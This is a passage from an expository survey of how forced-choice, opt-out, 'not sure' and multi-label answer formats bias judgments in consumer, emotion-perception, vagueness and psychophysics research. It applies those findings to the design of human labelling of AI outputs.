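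Adding a no-choice option most reduced the share of products that people choose when they are unsure what they want, such as a compromise between two extremes or a product that is average in every respect. It also strengthened the attraction effect, in which a product becomes more popular when the set includes another that is clearly worse than it. Seeing that one product is clearly better than another gives people a reason to choose it rather than choose nothing.

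The table uses invented numbers to show how this can change the winner. In both right-hand columns, 20 of 100 shoppers choose nothing. The percentages are shares of the 80 who still buy.

| Product | Forced choice | 20 leave in proportion | 20 leave, mostly from the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 35 | 28 (35%) | 33 (41%) |
| Middle | 40 | 32 (40%) | 24 (30%) |
| Expensive | 25 | 20 (25%) | 23 (29%) |

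If shoppers leave in proportion to each product's share, the middle product still wins with the same share. If 16 of the 20 who leave would have bought the middle product because they couldn't decide, the cheap one wins. The opt-out rate is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the rate alone whether the no-choice option has changed the ranking.

Similarly, when people must choose among several AI replies, a bland reply with no obvious faults might win because it is the safe pick for undecided judges, but lose its lead once they can reject all the replies. Dhar and Simonson studied products, so a split-ballot experiment with AI replies would be needed to test this.

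Forcing an answer can also favour extreme options. In *Coping with Ambivalence* (2002), Stephen Nowlis, Barbara Kahn and Ravi Dhar studied how leaving out a neutral answer affects people who see strong points both for and against a product, such as high quality and a high price. Without a neutral answer, these people tended to settle the conflict by relying on the feature that mattered most to them. Products that did well on that feature gained, even if they did badly on others.

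The direction of the bias therefore depends on how people deal with their doubts. In AI labelling, the guidelines may decide this. Labellers with mixed feelings about the half-refusal may judge it almost entirely by the copying instructions if the guidelines put helpfulness first, or only by the refusal if they put clear compliance first. Either way, the labels would agree well with one another, and nobody reading them would know that the labellers had doubts.

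### Choosing first, then accepting or rejecting

When someone uses a no-choice option to reject every product, researchers don't learn which one that person liked best. Jeff Brazell and colleagues (2006) examine a way around this in *The No-Choice Option and Dual Response Choice Designs*. In a dual-response design, people first choose the best product from the set, with no way to opt out, and then say whether they would buy anything.

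If people would reject everything in 400 of 1,000 choices, a single question with a no-choice option yields 600 comparisons between products, while the dual-response design yields 1,000 and still records the 400 rejections. Brazell and colleagues used a simulation to confirm that the dual-response design can give more precise estimates when many people would choose nothing.

The extra 400 comparisons are not as good as the rest, however, because they come from people who would have preferred not to choose, and Dhar and Simonson's results suggest that such people favour certain products. Researchers can use the second answer to identify these people, analyse their choices separately and see whether they differ, which an ordinary forced choice does not allow.

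For AI outputs, the two questions could be a relative one, "Which reply is better?", and an absolute one, "Is the better one good enough to use?" The second answer would distinguish two looping replies from two excellent ones, which a single "tie" button cannot do. A judge who cannot tell whether the replies are correct would still have no suitable answer, so the second question may also need a "not sure" option.

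### Tick all that apply, or yes and no

Select-all lists let people opt out of answering about an item by leaving its box empty. In *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (2006), Jolene Smyth and colleagues compared these lists with separate yes/no questions for each item. In all 16 comparisons, across two web surveys and one paper survey, people selected more items when they had to answer yes or no to each, and they also took longer.

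Smyth and colleagues concluded that the yes/no format makes people think about each item, while a select-all list lets them stop once they have ticked a few boxes. Stopping early is satisficing again, but here the format that demands an answer seems to reduce it. In a 2008 follow-up, Smyth and two colleagues found that yes/no questions by telephone also produced more selections than a select-all list on the web. Mario Callegaro and colleagues reviewed the experiments on the two formats in 2015 and found the same general pattern.

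People may say yes too readily, so a higher count is not necessarily more accurate. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment in which 59.6% of people agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions. When other people read the reverse statement, that social conditions are more to blame, only 43.2% disagreed. Without a tendency to agree, the two figures should have been about the same. Smyth and colleagues checked for this tendency in their data and found no substantial problem, but they could not compare most answers with the truth.

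An empty box can also mean that the item does not apply, that the person was unsure, or that they never read it. This ambiguity matters when people label tweets, and more when they label AI outputs that fit none of the labels. An evaluator could replace the boxes "complied" and "refused" with two questions, "Does the reply carry out any part of the request?" and "Does it refuse any part?" The half-refusal would get "yes" to both. The loop would get "no" to both if the labeller does not count one repeated sentence as part of a packing list, and the evaluator could tell those answers apart from skipped questions.

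## Perception experiments on blends and borderline cases

Perception researchers can make a picture that is 60% one thing and 40% another, then vary the answers people can choose from when they judge it. Survey researchers cannot control how mixed a person's opinion is. Blended pictures are the closest laboratory match for a hybrid output like the half-refusal, which also mixes two categories unequally.

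### Pictures between two objects

A morph is a computer-made blend of two pictures. A series of morphs might turn a turtle into a car in small steps. The share of people who answer "car" often stays near zero at first, climbs steeply around the middle and levels off near 100%. This gives an S-shaped curve instead of the straight line that would appear if answers followed the mixture exactly. Psychologists usually read the curve as categorical perception, in which people see a gradual change as a jump from one category to another. In an example from *Toward Inclusive Research*, by van Berlekom, Wiens and Gustafsson Sendén, close to 80% of people may call a face that is 60% female a woman.

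Most of these experiments make people choose between two answers. In 2010, Hartendorp and colleagues tested whether categorical perception also appears when people answer freely. When people named morphed objects in their own words, half of the morph series showed categorical perception. When people had to choose between two names, more of the series did, but there was little overlap between the two sets. Forced choice therefore did not simply strengthen an existing pattern, since some series showed categorical perception only with free naming.

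A third experiment suggested why. With free naming, a series was much more likely to show the sharp pattern if its two end objects looked alike, but with forced choice this similarity did not matter in the same way. The researchers concluded that the pattern depends on whether the morph still has the structure of an intact object. A blend of two very different objects may look like neither, and people can say so when they name it freely, but forced choice makes them pick one of the two.

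The small overlap may be partly an artefact of how the researchers classified the series. They had to sort each one as categorical or not, and they admitted that this was slightly arbitrary and itself a forced division into two. Some series near the cut-off could have been classified differently by chance.

Two buttons can also produce an S-shaped curve when perception is perfectly gradual. Suppose people judge the percentage of car in a picture correctly on average, but with a random error that has a standard deviation of 12 points. They press "car" whenever the picture looks more than half car. If m is the true percentage, then

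P("car") = Φ((m − 50)/12)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. For a picture that is 60% car this gives Φ(0.83), or about 80%, and for one that is 75% car it gives 98%. These imaginary people see no jump at all, yet their answers are as lopsided as the real answers about the 60% female face. A better test of categorical perception is whether people can tell two neighbouring pictures apart more easily when the category boundary lies between them.

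People who press "turtle" for a morph of a turtle and a car have often perceived some of the car too. In later experiments, Hartendorp found that people could recognise the weaker object in a morph when asked to, and that they answered more slowly after reading a word related to that object. A labeller who presses "refused" for the half-refusal may also have noticed the copying instructions, and a second question could have collected that information.

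### Emotion labels and "none of these"

Starting in the 1960s, the psychologist Paul Ekman and his colleagues showed people photographs of posed faces and asked them to choose the emotion from a short list, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. People in many countries largely agreed, and many psychologists took this as evidence that everyone recognises the same few expressions.

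James Russell, another psychologist, argued that the list could have produced the agreement. In 1993 he reported an experiment with a photograph that Ekman and David Matsumoto had published as an expression of anger. Most people called it contempt when they chose from one list, disgust when they chose from a second and frustration when they chose from a third. When the list included both anger and frustration, an average of 12.5% chose anger. Russell pointed out that if the face does show anger, forced choice can fail to produce agreement on the right answer, and if the other three labels are wrong, it can produce agreement on a wrong one.

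In *The forced-choice paradigm and the perception of facial expressions of emotion* (2001), Frank and Stennett added the answer "none of these terms are correct" to the list of emotion words. People no longer agreed on wrong labels, and they chose "none" when they saw a novel expression. Agreement on the standard expressions stayed above chance, and adding four more emotion words did not change the pattern. Frank and Stennett concluded that the original format may have been prone to false agreement but that the new answer seemed to fix it.

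Both results can be true, because the effect of a longer list depends on which words are added. "Frustration" is so close to anger that most people who would have chosen "anger" may choose it instead, while a word for a very different feeling would attract few of them. Agreement can also be above chance but still low. With six labels, chance is about 17%, so a face that 40% of people call angry would be well above chance even though most people chose another label.

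The novel expression resembles the degenerate loop in that neither fits any of the listed answers. A "none of these" button provides the missing category, and labellers would probably use it for the loop. It helps less with the half-refusal, where the categories overlap, because "complied" and "refused" each describe part of the reply and "none" would be false.

### Offering more than one label

Russell had also predicted that the classic results might look very different if people could choose several labels or use their own words. Schiano, Ehrlich and colleagues tested this in *Measuring and modeling facial affect* (2000), using photographs of drama students who had imagined a time when they felt each emotion strongly. One group of 18 Stanford students chose a single label for each photograph. Another 18 could choose several labels and had an "other" box, and a third group of 18 typed whatever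 they liked. Another 48 students then sorted the typed answers into categories.

In the forced-choice group, the share of answers that matched the intended emotion ranged from 82% for fear to 99% for happiness. The other formats gave similar results for every emotion except fear, which people who could answer more freely often labelled surprise (25%) or sadness (17%). Schiano and colleagues saw this as support for the classic findings. However, their main comparison included only the highest-rated label when someone had chosen several, so it left out any second emotion.

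Students who could choose several labels did so for 36.7% of the images, usually choosing two, while students who typed their answers named more than one emotion for only 1.2%. The researchers suggested that a list that allows several answers encourages people to give more than one.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the extra labels were not random. They tended to go to emotions whose expressions use some of the same facial muscles, so people were responding to something in the photographs. People also rated these emotions as weak. The participants who typed their answers probably noticed the same faint resemblances but didn't think them worth writing down. An evaluator therefore cannot use either format to count hybrid outputs, because the select-all rate includes slight traces of a second category and the free-text rate leaves out nearly everything but the main one. Asking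 how strongly each label applies, as Schiano and colleagues did, at least separates a trace from an even mixture.

Other researchers have concluded that mixtures are normal. According to *Subjective and objective difficulty of emotional facial expression perception from dynamic stimuli*, people readily use several emotions to describe even textbook expressions when allowed to. LaPalme, Barsade and colleagues (2023), in *The Meso-Expression Test (MET)*, treat emotions as categories with blurred edges, in which disgust often blends with contempt and fear with surprise. Their test therefore gives partial credit. Calling a disgusted face angry earns more credit than calling it amused, because anger has much more in common with disgust. A grader could score the price slip the same way, giving more credit for a right method with one wrong product than for a random number.

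*The effect of forced choice on facial emotion recognition* defends the forced-choice format. Its 33 participants correctly identified between 68% (fear) and 94% (happiness) of expressions, far above chance, and the paper concludes that the format reflects what people really recognise. However, high scores do not rebut Russell's objection that the list of options itself helps to produce them.

Adams and Weisbuch (2026), in *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research*, raise the objection at an earlier stage, the choice of photographs. Researchers usually put a face into a standard set because most people gave it the same label, and they often make morphs from faces in those sets. This selection leaves out faces that people found mixed or hard to name. An AI test set can have the same flaw. If its makers remove every output that labellers disagreed about,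 two buttons will seem to work well because the outputs that would show their limits are gone.

### Free labels and paired faces among the Hadza

Comparing answer formats is most informative when participants did not grow up with the researchers' categories. In the first study in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues, 2020), 43 Hadza from northern Tanzania and 45 Americans saw six posed faces and said in their own words what each person was feeling. The Americans gave the expected emotion word or a synonym 73% of the time, and the Hadza 24%. Almost half of the Hadza answers described an action, such as looking or crying, compared with 6% of the American answers.

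In the second study, 54 Hadza adults heard a short story that named an emotion and chose the matching face from two. Everyone can get half of these right by guessing, so Gendron and colleagues corrected the scores before comparing the methods. If p is the share of right answers and n is the number of choices, the corrected score is

(p − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n)

which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect score. Among the people who did both studies, agreement with the expected answers was still lower for free labels than for the choice between faces.

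Pairs were much easier when one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant. The Hadza chose the expected face on about 77% to 80% of these trials, or 54% to 61% after correction. The most direct test of emotion perception paired faces that were equally unpleasant and intense, so people had to recognise the particular emotion. The table compares the Hadza results on those trials with the free labels for the same three expressions. The corrected column applies the formula to the overall estimates for each expression.

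| Expression | Expected word in free labelling | Expected face chosen from two | Choice corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scowl (anger) | 67% | 61% | 22% |
| Wide-eyed gasp (fear) | 7% | 72% | 44% |
| Wrinkled nose (disgust) | 0% | 59% | 18% |

The first and last columns have similar averages, 25% and 28%, but the results differ for every expression. In free labelling, anger appears well recognised and fear hardly recognised at all, while fear ranks first when people choose between faces. An evaluator who compared only the averages would conclude that the format made little difference.

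Both columns are imperfect measures of what people saw. The Hadza also used their word for anger for 17% to 26% of the wrinkled-nose, gasping and pouting faces, so the 67% for the scowl partly reflects how widely they used the word. A dictionary of their language contained only 21 clear terms for mental states, so free labelling can understate what people recognise. But someone choosing between two faces can, without seeing fear in the wide-eyed one, pick it for a frightening story simply because a person in danger would look around.

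Agreement also depends on how researchers code the answers. For the pouting face, 12% of the Hadza said "sad" and 42% said "crying". A researcher who counts "crying" as sadness will find much more agreement with the Americans than one who doesn't. Gendron and colleagues coded the two separately, because people can describe what a face is doing without inferring a feeling behind it.

They concluded that there was little evidence of universal emotion perception, although people everywhere may tell pleasant expressions from unpleasant ones. They also argued that the classic studies could have overestimated agreement, since participants could often pick the right answer just by telling pleasant from unpleasant. Similarly, when labellers compare a polite AI reply with a curt one side by side, they can agree on the winner without judging whether either is correct.

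### Two buttons, four buttons or a text box

Free text can be just as restrictive as two buttons, although the face experiments so far make it look like the more neutral format. Van Berlekom and colleagues morphed 18 pairs of faces from a woman into a man in seven steps and asked 100 people in Stockholm, "How would you gender categorize this person?" Of these, 32 people got the buttons "woman" and "man", 36 also got "other" and "I don't know", and 32 got an empty text box.

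More than half of the people with four buttons used one of the extra answers at least once, mostly for faces near the middle of the series. Only two of the 32 people with a text box wrote anything other than a word for woman or man. The odds ratio was 5.56, with a range from 1.1 to 28, so the direction of the difference is clear but its size is uncertain. Among the answers that named a woman or a man, the split was about the same in all three groups.

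This seems to contradict Hartendorp's result, where free naming weakened the sharp pattern, but the questions were different. A question about gender brings two words to mind, whereas "What is this object?" has no standard pair of answers. People could type other words in the text box, but nothing prompted them to. Similarly, a labeller asked to describe in her own words whether a model refused could easily write "yes" or "no", and the evaluator would learn no more about a half-refusal than from two buttons.

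Participants chose "other" and "I don't know" mainly for the androgynous faces, which suggests that the extra buttons revealed doubts rather than created them. People who used a button merely because it was there would have spread their choices more evenly across the faces. Frank and Stennett's novel expression provides a similar check. Evaluators can do the same by including some clear refusals and clear answers among the outputs. If labellers often choose "partly complied" for those, the option is drawing labels that should have gone to the other options.

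In an earlier experiment with 71 people, van Berlekom and colleagues used sliders instead of buttons. Some participants rated each face on one scale from "woman" to "man". Others used two separate scales, one from "not woman" to "woman" and one from "not man" to "man". This second group could rate a face as both or neither, but they rarely did. The higher they rated a face on one scale, the lower they usually rated it on the other, with a correlation of −0.86.

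On both versions, ratings differed by about 59 points between the 33% and 67% female faces, although the blend differed by only 34 percentage points. The researchers interpreted this as categorical perception. The result shows that buttons are not the only cause of sharp answers. But comparing the two differences assumes that equal steps in the computer's blend look equally large to people. A small change in the jaw or brow may matter more in the middle of the series than at the ends.

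The two-scale result suggests that asking separate questions about an AI output will not always reveal a mixture. If labellers think of compliance as the opposite of refusal, they may rate one and reverse that rating for the other. Questions about different parts of the reply, such as whether it carries out any part of the request, make this less likely.

### When a man is tall and not tall

Words have borderline cases too. A man of 5 feet 11 inches may be neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, even to someone who knows his exact height. Philosophers disagree about whether "he is tall" is true of such a man. According to gap theories, it is neither true nor false; according to glut theories, it is both; and according to degree theories, it is partly true. Epistemicists hold that there is a sharp boundary between tall and not tall, but that nobody knows where it lies.

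In 1999 Nicolao Bonini and colleagues tried to test these theories by asking Italian students for numbers. One group gave the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is tall, and the other gave the greatest height that makes it false. In one study the averages were 179.6 cm and 164.1 cm, which left a gap of more than 15 cm where the first group would not say "true" and the second would not say "false". Similar gaps appeared for phrases with an exact but unfamiliar boundary, such as "at least average height among 30-year-old Italians". The researchers concluded that people also treat "tall" as having a sharp boundary, but are unsure where it is.

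Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach, in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, object that a blank for "the smallest height" presupposes that there is one. Someone who thinks "tall" has no exact boundary cannot say so by writing a number. When Serchuk and colleagues ran a version of the experiment, some students left the blank empty or wrote that the question was absurd.

They also found an ambiguity in the sentence the students had to complete, which said a man is tall if his height is "greater than or equal to" some number. Someone who puts the boundary at 170 cm can truthfully write 180, because a man of 180 cm or more is certainly tall. Cautious people would choose such safe numbers, and this alone would produce a difference between the groups. When Serchuk and colleagues removed the ambiguity, the results were very different and no longer supported the original conclusion.

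Sam Alxatib and Jeffry Pelletier (2011) showed 76 students a picture of five men in a police line-up and asked whether statements about each man were true or false, with "can't tell" as a third answer. For the man who was 5 feet 11 inches, 46.1% said it was true that he was tall, but 67.1% said it was false that he was not tall. Those two judgments are equivalent in classical logic, but at least 21% of the students called "not tall" false without calling "tall" true. Fewer than one in ten chose "can't tell" for either statement.

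Many students also accepted that the man was "tall and not tall", and many accepted that he was "neither tall nor not tall". Paul Égré, Vincent de Gardelle and David Ripley reported similar answers about borderline colours in 2013. People who accept such sentences may mean that the man is tall by a lenient standard and not tall by a strict one, so they are not necessarily confused. In a later mathematical model, Égré assumes that people perceive height with random error and compare it with a personal cut-off, which is stricter for "clearly tall" than for "tall". He uses this to predict how often people will accept "tall and not tall" compared with each half of the sentence.

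AI evaluations can go wrong by treating "not refused" as "complied". A rater may say that a half-refusal is not a refusal and also that it did not comply. If a form asks only one of these questions and the evaluator assumes the opposite answer to the other, the compliance rate will depend on which question was asked.

### How the answers favour a theory

Serchuk and colleagues asked 350 students to judge statements about a woman called Susan, who was a borderline case of "rich" or "heavy", and gave them six answers to choose from. The table shows percentages for the two words combined.

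| Answer | "Susan is not rich/heavy" | "It is not the case that Susan is rich/heavy" |
|---|---|---|
| True | 16 | 36 |
| False | 15 | 19 |
| Neither | 28 | 16 |
| Partially | 23 | 10 |
| Both | 7 | 4 |
| Don't know | 11 | 16 |

For the shorter statement, 58% of the students chose "neither", "partially" or "both", declining to put Susan on either side. The students who chose "true" or "false" split almost evenly, 55 to 51, so anyone who saw only those answers would think that people disagreed about her.

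A suitable list of answers can produce support for each theory. "Neither" was about four times as popular as "both", which favours gaps over gluts. But Alxatib and Pelletier's students often accepted "both" when asked to mark the statement "tall and not tall" true or false. A list with "partially" produces evidence for degrees of truth, and a list with only "true", "false" and "can't tell" would hide "neither", "both" and "partially" answers alike. Some people would then choose "can't tell" for lack of anything better, and epistemicists could read this as ignorance of a hidden boundary.

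The second column shows that wording also affected the answers. "It is not the case that Susan is rich" means nearly the same as "Susan is not rich", but it got more than twice the share of "true" answers. Only 32% of students called it true that Susan was either rich or not rich, which is always true in textbook logic, and 39% called it false, perhaps because they took "either" to mean that she clearly belonged on one side.

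Adding an answer option can also change how people read the existing ones. Alxatib and Pelletier warn that people who see a third option between "true" and "false" may start to read those words as "completely true" and "completely false", and so might put even a quite tall man in the middle. The same could happen when "partly complied" is added to an evaluation form. A labeller who used to mark a reply with one missing detail as "complied" may now reserve that answer for perfect replies. The compliance rate would then fall even though the model had not changed, so rates from before and after the option was added are not comparable.

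### Different cut-offs or different criteria

People who give different yes/no answers about a borderline item may be applying the same test more or less strictly, or applying different tests. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, call the first vagueness and the second ambiguity. Their example is whether hiking and darts are sports. People who care about physical effort will accept hiking more readily than darts, while people who care about rules and competition will accept darts more readily.

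The pattern of answers across several items can show whether people are using different criteria or only different cut-offs. If everyone uses the same criteria, they all rank the items in the same order and differ only in where they set the cut-off. Some will count only hiking as a sport and others will count both hiking and darts, but apart from occasional slips, nobody will count only darts. Verheyen and Storms asked 250 students to sort 24 items for each of eight categories, such as sports, tools and vegetables. They used a statistical model to identify hidden groups of people who ranked the items differently, and found that different criteria explained some of the disagreement usually attributed to different cut-offs.

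Evaluators can look for the same pattern. Suppose one labeller accepts the half-refusal and rejects the price slip, while another does the opposite. If this happens consistently across similar replies, a difference in strictness can't explain it. The first labeller probably cares most about errors and the second about refusals. Adding a "partly acceptable" option would give both a softer answer, but they would still be judging different things. Separate questions about accuracy and refusal would work better.

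### Answers with a width

A judge can also give a range instead of a point. In *Capturing richer information* (Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell, 2021), people answer by drawing an ellipse on a scale, and the software records where it starts and ends. A small ellipse in the middle means a definite neutral answer, and one that covers the whole scale means the person doesn't know. An ordinary scale would record both as the midpoint. A separate "don't know" button distinguishes them, but people who know a little must then choose between giving a best guess and admitting their doubt.

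Ellerby and colleagues tested the method by varying the questions. People drew wider ellipses when the right answer covered a larger range, when they had less information and when the wording was less clear.

That sensitivity to several things at once makes a single wide ellipse hard to interpret. It can mean that the correct answer is a range, as with the faces of an ordinary die, which run from 1 to 6. It can also express doubt about a single number, such as the total of two dice about to be thrown, which could be anything from 2 to 12. A labeller might mark the half-refusal from 1 to 4 for helpfulness because one part deserves a 1 and the other a 4. Someone who doesn't understand phones might draw the same ellipse because she can't tell what the reply is worth.

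People's ellipses matched real ranges well but were too narrow when they expressed doubt, which is consistent with overconfidence. Evaluators who use intervals would do best to tell labellers whether to mark the range of quality within a reply or their own uncertainty about it. Asking for the range suits hybrid outputs, and people draw ranges more accurately. A narrow interval from an unsure labeller may hide a good deal of doubt.

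## Psychophysical experiments on guessing and "not sure"

Psychophysicists study how people perceive physical things such as weights, tones and lights, and they have disagreed about whether to offer a "not sure" answer since the 1850s. Their experiments usually have a known right answer, unlike surveys that offer "don't know" or questions about what a morph shows. When one weight is heavier than another, for example, researchers can count how often people get it wrong with each answer format.

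### The criterion

Suppose someone listens for a faint tone and says after each trial whether they heard it. Background noise varies, so even a trial without a tone can sound a little like one. The listener says "yes" when the evidence reaches a certain level, called the criterion. Two people with equally good hearing can have different criteria.

Signal detection theory separates the criterion from sensitivity. In this example, the evidence averages 0 when there is no tone and 1 when there is, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The distance between the averages, written d′, measures sensitivity and is 1 for both listeners in this table.

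| Listener | Criterion | Says "yes" to a tone | Says "yes" to silence | Right in a forced comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 76% |
| Strict | 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 76% |

Judging by the tones they report, the lenient listener seems to hear much better. In a forced comparison, both listeners hear two intervals and must say which one contains the tone. Each picks the interval with stronger evidence of a tone, so the criterion no longer matters. Both are right Φ(d′/√2), or 76%, of the time.

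Bedggood, Ahmad and colleagues (2020), in *Are you sure?*, call forced choice the gold standard for measuring thresholds. However, someone who saw nothing is still right half the time, and researchers need about twice as many trials as with yes/no questions. Backus, Blaha and Czuba (2025), in *The N-Alternative Optional Choice Experiment*, also describe patients who object during vision tests, asking, "I didn't see anything, why do I have to guess?"

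Labellers who mark single replies as "acceptable" have criteria too, so a strict team and a lenient team can report different rates for the same model. Asking which of two replies is better removes much of that difference, but offering an opt-out answer brings some of it back, because people differ in how unsure they must be before they opt out. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares ways of collecting aesthetic judgments and found that annotators called ties in anywhere from 0% to 25.7% of comparisons. Those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus ranking, and the paper suggests that too many ties hide real differences in quality. But frequent ties also leave fewer wins and losses to rank from, which would make an annotator's ranking noisier even if they judged quality just as well.

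### Uneven guessing

Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics, asked people to compare weights. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2019), in *The Do's and Don'ts of Psychophysical Methods for Interpretability of Psychometric Functions*, recount that he began with forced choice but later discarded all those experiments and let people say they were undecided. He counted each undecided answer as half right and half wrong. Other researchers kept the undecided answer until signal detection theory became dominant. After that, they usually told people to guess when undecided, but analysed the answers as if no one had been undecided.

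García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, argue that this mixes up what people perceive with how they guess. In their model, a person compares two items and perceives some difference, D, which is positive when the second seems greater. The person chooses the second item if D is above an upper boundary and the first if D is below a lower one. In between, the person can't tell. If the format forces an answer, a share g of these undecided cases becomes "second", so that

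P("second") = P(D above the upper boundary) + g × P(D between the boundaries)

If two weights are identical, the boundaries are at −1 and 1, and D has a standard deviation of 1.41, a person perceives each weight as heavier 24% of the time and is undecided the other 52%. Someone who guesses "second" in 80% of the undecided cases will say "second" 66% of the time, since 24 + 0.8 × 52 ≈ 66. A researcher could easily conclude that a weight feels heavier when people lift it second. With a third answer for undecided cases, the researcher would see 24%, 52% and 24%, with no bias toward either weight.

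Presenting the items equally often in each order cancels the lean, but forced answers can still understate what people perceive. Suppose one weight is heavier by one unit on the same scale. The person perceives this correctly 50% of the time, is undecided 42% of the time and perceives the opposite 8% of the time. When researchers pool both orders, half of the undecided cases count as right, for a total of 71%. The same person would score 76% if they always went by the sign of D. Counting undecided answers as half right also gives 71%. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana advise against both practices and recommend collecting three kinds of answer and modelling each separately.

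AI evaluators often randomise which reply appears on the left, and this likewise cancels a habit of guessing "left". Randomising does not cancel habits that depend on the replies themselves. For example, if undecided labellers always pick the longer reply, it gains votes whichever side it is on.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana compared the formats by simulating 2,000 observers and estimating each one's true settings from the simulated answers. Three-answer data gave more accurate estimates than forced-choice data, which located the boundaries very poorly. But the simulation assumed that the indecision model was correct, and it set the boundaries so wide that every observer would be undecided about at least 84% of identical pairs. The advantage of three answers would be smaller for people who are rarely undecided.

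### Whether a guess contains information

Under the indecision model, an undecided person who has to answer makes a pure guess, whereas under signal detection theory the person still has slightly more evidence for one item and can use it. If signal detection theory is right, the forced answers to the undecided cases in the example with the heavier weight would be correct 62% of the time instead of 50%, which accounts for the gap between 76% and 71%.

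Both theories can explain why people lean towards one answer, since a single misplaced criterion has much the same effect as uneven guessing. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* fitted both models to 19 sets of answers that showed such a lean, and the signal detection model did better in 18. However, the comparison penalised the indecision model for having two more parameters. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana had already pointed out that the two models can fit forced-choice data almost equally well, and when the fits are that close, such a penalty puts the simpler model ahead.

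*Stuck on a Plateau?* applies the indecision model to judging which of two signals came first. The model is more plausible for that task than for comparing AI replies. If two signals are too close together, people may perceive them as simultaneous, so a forced answer is no better than chance. A labeller comparing two 300-word replies rarely perceives them as identical, and is more likely to have a faint preference that she doesn't trust.

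In 1973 Charles Watson and three colleagues tested whether an "uncertain" answer changes measured sensitivity. Listeners chose between two alternatives or said "uncertain", and the researchers used instructions to vary how willing they were to say it. According to Watson's (2007) summary on a mailing list for hearing researchers, use of "uncertain" ranged from 0 to 75%, while d′, the measure of sensitivity, stayed essentially the same.

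This result depends on the researchers' decision to treat "uncertain" as the middle of a three-point scale instead of discarding it. Dropping the undecided cases from the example with the heavier weight would raise the person's share of correct answers from 76% to 86%, with no improvement in perception. Evaluators who discard "not sure" labels can likewise make a cautious team look more skilled than a bold one.

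### Counting dots

The most direct comparison for image judgments comes from Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*. To find out whether studies of picture quality should offer "not sure", they showed people patterns of dots and asked which of two contained more. They used dots because ordinary pictures have no reliable answer key. Compression sometimes removes noise, so a slightly compressed photograph can look better than the original.

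The researchers recruited 254 people online and excluded 19 for failing easy questions or skipping too many. Each person answered 40 questions in each format, with the formats in random order. In every question, one pattern had 300 dots and the other had between 302 and 340. The patterns stayed on screen for five seconds, and people then had three seconds to answer. In the forced format, the researchers instructed people to guess when undecided.

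The table compares the two formats on the same 9,332 questions. The percentages come from adding up the published counts.

| Measure | Forced choice | With "not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 71.7% | 65.3% |
| Wrong | 28.3% | 24.7% |
| "Not sure" | not offered | 10.0% |
| Extra dots needed to be right 75% of the time | 25.2 | 27.1 |
| Rank correlation between accuracy and number of dots | 0.83 | 0.87 |
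| Median mental demand, from 0 to 100 | 77.5 | 75.0 |

For the last three rows, the researchers either counted each "not sure" as half right or asked people about their workload. Accuracy rose more steadily with the number of dots when "not sure" was available, and a smooth curve fitted the results better. Jenadeleh and colleagues therefore recommended offering "not sure" over forced choice.

The benefits were modest, though. Median overall workload was 57.5 in both formats, and only mental demand, one of six workload scales, differed significantly. The better fit is partly arithmetic, because counting "not sure" as half a point adds less variation than scoring a random guess as 0 or 1. Forced choice gave a slightly more precise estimate of how many extra dots people needed.

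The counts also give some evidence that guesses contain information. Without the button, there were 931 fewer "not sure" answers, 603 more right answers and 328 more wrong ones. If those extra answers came from people who would have pressed "not sure", they were right about 65% of the time. That favours signal detection theory, and it would explain why people seemed to need more dots in the "not sure" version, where each doubtful answer scored only half a point. The evidence is not strong, because the overall difference between the two curves was only moderately significant (p = 0.02).

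People also used "not sure" much less than they should have. When the patterns differed by two dots, 14% of answers were "not sure", 45% were right and 41% were wrong, so people who chose a pattern did little better than chance. Like a low skip rate, a low "not sure" rate in AI labelling can hide a lot of guessing.

If forced guesses are better than chance, evaluators can keep them and also record doubt. Bedggood and colleagues asked five young adults which of two intervals contained a spot of light, and whether they were "absolutely certain". They were certain but wrong in fewer than 1% of trials. In simulations based on these results, using the certainty answers cut the number of trials needed for a given accuracy by about 30% to 40%. For the price slip, a labeller could choose "correct" or "incorrect" and then say whether she had checked the sum. Paid labellers may be less honest about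 their doubts than these optometry students, who had nothing at stake.

### Compressed pictures and cleaned-up speech

Later studies of compressed pictures and AI-processed speech gave all participants a third answer option. They had no forced-choice group, so they cannot repeat the earlier comparison, but they show how the option works in practice.

Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images*, collected about 440,000 answers on which of two compressed pictures was more distorted. They wrote that they offered "not sure" partly because the dot experiment had found the same curve with and without it, but that experiment had found a significant difference.

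In some of their questions, people compared a picture with itself, and those who chose a side picked "right" much more often than "left". After the researchers removed unreliable batches of answers, the two sides were chosen equally often. This suggests that careless workers caused the bias toward "right". It doesn't show that careful people guess evenly when forced to choose, because here they could press "not sure".

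Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression*, used the same method for pictures compressed by neural networks. They screened workers by averaging an accuracy score, where "not sure" earned 0.5, and a consistency score, where repeating an answer earned 1. A worker who always pressed "not sure" would average 0.75, above both of the study's cut-offs, 0.66 and 0.70. Evaluators who give partial credit for "not sure" should check separately for people who use it to avoid the work.

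Being unable to tell two outputs apart is also different from having no preference between them. In *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, Jepsen and Jensen (2026) tested the two separately with 92 listeners and four AI systems that remove noise from speech. In one task, listeners heard three clips, two of them identical, and picked the odd one out. They were right 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In the other, they heard two clips and chose either the one they would prefer for everyday listening or "no preference". They chose a clip in 68% of trials.

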